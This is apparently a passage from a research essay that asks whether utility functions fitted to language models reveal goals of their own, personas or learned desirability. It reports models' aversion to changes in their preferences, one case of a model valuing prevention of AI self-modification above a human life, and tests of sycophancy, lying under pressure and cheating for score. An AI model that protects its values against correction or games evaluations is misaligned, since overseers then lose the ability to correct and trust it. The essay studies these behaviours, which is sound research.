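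Trhlik and colleagues also compared ratios of utilities after setting the utility of "no change" to zero in every context. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. Part of this spread is noise, because the largest of five uncertain estimates always exceeds the smallest, and a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. For human lives measured against $1 million or $100 million, where that problem is smaller, the largest ratio was still nearly twice the smallest.

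Some of the shifts affected outcomes that matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

Mazeika and colleagues had reported a related result. When their survey described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, larger models were more averse to large reversals. They add that this doesn't mean present-day models resist changes to their values. An agent determined to protect its values would presumably want to do so whatever it was writing, so the variation in Claude's answers is some evidence against such a goal, though weak, because a model writing a school essay may argue for a position it wouldn't otherwise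 take. Trhlik and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user expects.

### Three explanations of one ranking

A model's consistent ranking could have at least three sources. It could be a ranking of how desirable things are, learned from text and common to most models. It could be the preferences of whatever character the prompt evokes, which by default is a helpful assistant. Or it could reflect the model's own goals, which stay the same whichever character it plays.

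| Explanation | Other models | Other prompts | Behaviour beyond the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability learned from text | Similar rankings after similar training data | Similar, unless the prompt asks for someone else's view | Judgements and advice follow the ranking, but effort need not |
| The character's preferences | Similar if developers train similar assistants | The ranking changes with the character | The model does what the character would do, including trying harder if the character would |
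| The model's own goals | Could differ, even between similar assistants | Part of the ranking survives every change of character | The model works towards the goals, even when nobody has asked it to |

All three explanations predict that a utility function will fit the answers well. Suppose a researcher starts by assigning a probability of 25 percent to each of them and to a fourth, that the answers are unconnected opinions. The researcher also thinks that an accuracy of 94 percent on held-out pairs would almost never occur if the answers were unconnected opinions, but would occur nine times out of ten under each of the other explanations.

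| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of 94% accuracy | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected opinions | 25% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Desirability learned from text | 25% | 90% | 33.2% |
| The character's preferences | 25% | 90% | 33.2% |
| The model's own goals | 25% | 90% | 33.2% |

The 94 percent result nearly rules out unconnected opinions, but it doesn't change the relative odds of the other three explanations. To get the new odds between two explanations, multiply the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. For any two of these three, the ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1. Someone who thought learned desirability was ten times as likely as the model's own goals before seeing the result should still think so afterward.

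Zhou and Ackerman found that fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. A chooser with goals would prefer saving more lives, but so would a model playing a kind character or one trained on a lot of writing about ethics. To tell these explanations apart, we need results that are more likely under some of them than others.

### Predicting a model from other models

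The three explanations imply different levels of agreement between models. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities of every pair of models in their survey and found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They suggest that models learn similar values from overlapping training data, much as they do similar facts.

Some of this convergence would appear even if small and large models had the same underlying preferences, because small models answer less consistently. If noise makes up a share of the variation in each set of utilities, the observed correlation is roughly

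r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of the variation that aren't noise. Two models with a true correlation of 0.9 would show 0.86 if both shares were 0.95, but only 0.36 if both were 0.4. The similarity of the large models is real either way. What the trend can't establish without a correction for noise is that values converge as models grow.

We'd expect this similarity between models if they learn from text what is desirable, or if companies train similar assistants. If the models have goals of their own, similar training could make those goals similar too, but the similarity can be explained without them. It is modest evidence against each model having its own distinctive goals. It also raises the practical question of whether a utility function fitted to one model predicts that model's choices any better than a function fitted to other models.

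Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked a similar question about models' descriptions of their own behaviour. They measured how 12 models from six companies behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating to get a better score. Each evaluation covers many situations. In the sycophancy test, each situation is an academic subject, and the researchers recorded how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. They then tried to predict the situations in which each behaviour would be most common.

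| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only a general description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model predicts itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model predicts "capable AI agents in general" from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models predict themselves from the same questions | 0.35 |
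| The average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

A model's predictions about itself were therefore no better than its predictions about AI agents in general. Its answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.27. The comparison suggests that the 0.24 for self-prediction, which on its own would have looked like modest self-knowledge, comes mostly from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

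Blandfort and Pawar list *Utility Engineering* and the donation study by Slama and colleagues among the work that lacks such a baseline. Their own experiment doesn't show how well the baseline would do in those studies, because they tested descriptions of behaviour, while a fitted utility function uses a model's actual choices. But fitted utilities have the same problem. If the average ranking of six models predicted a seventh model's choices with 94 percent accuracy, we would have learned nothing specific to the seventh model from its own utilities. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to seven models, so they could test this baseline wherever two or more models were given the same outcomes. The most informative pairs would be those where a model's own utilities and the average of the others predict different choices.

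How well other models predict one model's behaviour varies widely with the kind of behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of behaviour that is specific to a model as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation with the other models' average and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was about 4 percent for which subjects a model finds hard, and as high as 97 percent for when an agent breaks the policies it is supposed to follow.

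We can apply the formula roughly to the experiments in which models chose their work, using one other model as the baseline and ignoring noise. The correlations reported earlier were 0.79 for types of question and 0.53 for sectors of the economy, so the baseline leaves about 38 percent of the variation in the question rankings and 72 percent in the sector rankings unexplained. Both figures are probably too high, since noise lowers the correlations and an average of many models predicts better than a single one. Still, sectors look more promising than question types for finding preferences specific to one model.

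### One model, many rankings

The same model can express very different utilities when it plays different characters. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 politicians and typical party members, with prompts such as "You are Joe Biden." The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. If the utilities follow a joint normal distribution, Sanders's would predict only about 54 percent of Trump's choices, where guessing would get 50 percent.

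The 0.98 correlation also shows how consistent a simulated character can be. By the formula above, a correlation that high means noise accounts for at most about 4 percent of the variation in either set of utilities. Llama gives a stable ranking when simulating Sanders, and a very different one for Trump, without having the goals of either. A precise and repeatable utility function can therefore describe a simulated character instead of the model's own goals.

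The simulated politicians' choices could reflect either a character's preferences or desirability learned from text, because Llama also learned from text what Sanders and Trump support. Repeating Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiment with simulated politicians would test these explanations. If the character has preferences that motivate it, a simulated Trump should write a better essay when the prize is a border wall than when it is a carbon tax, but the essays could be equally good if the model is only reporting what Trump would call desirable.

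Some evidence from a model's internal activity suggests that its characters share more than a set of opinions. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 27B to adopt several personas and fitted separate utilities to each one's choices between tasks. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the default assistant. But when the researchers applied a probe trained on the assistant to the model's activity as the evil persona, its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with that persona's utilities. This correlation is weak, but a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have produced a negative one.

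Under the evil persona, the probe also scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, the reverse of its scores under the assistant persona. The scores of a similar probe trained on a separate text encoder did not reverse, so the words of the conversation don't easily explain the change. Gemma seems to use some of the same internal mechanisms to represent each persona's preferences, even though the preferences differ.

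If a model had goals of its own beneath its personas, probes trained on different personas might pick up something that stays the same. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a preference that persisted across personas. This is weak evidence against hidden goals, because they looked only at choices between tasks, mostly with personas created by prompts, and the method may not work for deeper changes. When they trained Qwen 3.5 122B to be a sadist, a probe for the assistant's preferences barely predicted the sadist's.

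Whether a goal belongs to the model or to its character matters for prediction. After a prompt or further training changes the character, utilities fitted to the default assistant should still predict choices if they describe the model's own goals, but they could fail completely if they describe only the character's. People affected by the model's actions may not care about the difference, since a character that pursues a goal can do the same damage.

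### Training a new ranking

Training can also give a model a new ranking. When Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the votes of simulated citizens, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. They imitated a citizens' assembly by building the citizens' profiles from US census data and assigning each a party at random. They claim that the method generalises to new scenarios.

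That claim would need a test on outcomes missing from the training data, and the way they split the data suggests there were practically none. They trained on 10,196 of their 12,746 questions, which is exactly 80 percent, rounded down. We'd expect that number if they split the questions at random, but setting aside whole outcomes would produce it only by coincidence.

The reduction in political bias would be evidence of transfer if the 150 US policies used to measure it were absent from the training. The free answers, which matched the highest-utility option 30.0 percent of the time instead of 36.6, don't establish transfer either, as we saw. A stronger test would leave whole topics, such as health or animals, out of the training and then compare the trained model's choices on those topics with new votes.

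The assembly is an odd model for a value system because each question went to a new group of six rather than to a single chooser. Even a fixed group's majority votes can form a cycle, as they would if a third of the citizens held each of the three rankings given earlier. Yet Llama learned to predict the votes of these changing groups about as well as some fitted utilities predict the choices of the model they describe. So choices can be this predictable even when they don't express any agent's goals.

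The training may have given Llama the assembly's values or only taught it which answers to give. Its accuracy on test questions would be the same in both cases. If the training changed its values, it should also change which tasks Llama picks, what it recommends to users and when it gives up on a task, even though the training questions don't directly teach it to do those things.

### Is being predictable enough?

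Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a goal. On one view, it is enough that attributing the goal to a system lets us predict its behaviour. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every item. Attributing beliefs and desires to people passes this test because it lets us predict much of their behaviour from very little information. If we can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win, then in this sense it does want to win.

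Fitted utilities also pass Dennett's test for a real pattern when applied to survey answers, because they describe the answers in fewer bits than a full list. With 150 outcomes there are 11,175 pairs, so listing the preferred option in each pair takes 11,175 bits. A ranking of the outcomes takes about 870 bits. If the ranking is right for 94 percent of the pairs, identifying the exceptions takes up to about 3,660 more, which brings the total to at most about 41 percent of the full list.

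So far, a good fit shows a pattern in survey answers. Dennett's approach justifies talk of goals when the same few assumptions predict many kinds of behaviour, including behaviour we haven't seen before. By that standard, the successful prediction of donation advice counts in favour of attributing goals to a model, and the failure to predict effort counts against it. Dennett also accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same behaviour without either being wrong. "It wants fewer people to be poor" and "it picks what most people would call better" may both summarise a model's answers. The first description is more useful only if it predicts something the second doesn't.

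MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a score. They ask how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is pursuing a given utility function than by guessing at random. The assumption doesn't require perfect pursuit. The researchers consider every level of success, from the worst possible to the best, and for each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. They keep whichever of these predicts the system best. The score is then the average, over the system's decisions, of

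ln(predicted probability of the decision) − ln(1 / number of options).

In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and runs towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so the first term averages 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away gets the same score, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident.

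The measure doesn't properly apply to survey answers, although the formula gives a score of 0.47 when utilities predict 94 percent of choices with 94 percent confidence in each prediction. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a utility function it can't affect. Answering "A" doesn't deliver a kayak to anyone, so the survey answers show no goal-directedness towards kayaks. A researcher could instead assign utility to the answer itself, but then any system that always gives the same answer to the same question would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model with respect to the text it produces wouldn't be very informative.

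Choices between tasks that the model must carry out do meet the condition, because the choice determines which task gets done. The measure would also need a harder comparison than random guessing. Suppose a model's own utilities predict 94 percent of its choices, and the average ranking of other models predicts 90 percent, each again with confidence that matches its accuracy. The gain over random guessing is 0.47, but the gain over that average ranking is about 0.10. About four-fifths of the apparent goal-directedness would then be common to the whole group of models.

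MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the score depends on the situations in which researchers observe the system. They suggest that true goals might be those that keep predicting behaviour after the situation changes, while spurious ones predict it only in the situations where they were first observed. Having a goal would then partly mean that the goal predicts behaviour in new situations, so a high score on held-out pairs would be only a first step towards showing that a system has one.

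In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such score can be objective. In one example, a black hole replaces a mouse's cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it runs. Whether the mouse then counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the researcher sets up the problem. They also ask how we could tell a mouse that wants this piece of cheese from one that wants any cheese, or one that wants to stop being hungry. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

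Rajcic and Søgaard are right that researchers choose which descriptions of a model's goal to compare, but many of those descriptions predict different choices. A model that prefers saving 1,000 people to saving one might value lives or might just favour large numbers, and asking it to choose between 1,000 deaths and one death would distinguish the two. Rajcic and Søgaard also show that no list of such tests is ever complete, so some uncertainty about the exact goal remains, as it does with people.

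The opposing view is that a goal has to be an internal state that causes the behaviour. Two models might both write careful reports, one because it wants the project to succeed and the other because training has made careful reports a habit. As long as careful reports help the project, the same utility function predicts both models' behaviour. Their behaviour could diverge if careless work would help more, and we could predict what each model would do if we knew what caused its behaviour. So safety researchers have good reason to care about causes even if they accept Dennett's account of goals.

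Looking inside a model doesn't remove the problem of interpretation, however. Gilg and colleagues could control Gemma's choices between tasks by shifting its internal activity in one direction, so they had found a cause of those choices, but it is less clear what that direction represents. The same probe also gave true statements clearly different scores from false ones, without being trained to do so. The direction may track something broader than preference, such as whether a response suits the character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues argue that it doesn't simply represent obedience to the persona prompt, because shifting the activity could also make a persona choose a task that its prompt told it to dislike.

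An experiment that changes such an internal state and then measures behaviour well beyond the original choices would help both views. Suppose raising a model's internal score for a charity made the model recommend that charity more often, work harder for it and persist longer after errors. This would give Dennett's followers a pattern that covers many kinds of behaviour and show their opponents what causes it. Gilg and colleagues ran a limited test of this kind with open-ended prompts. Shifting Gemma's activity along the assistant's preference direction made the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, while the assistant changed its stance on some questions without becoming evil.
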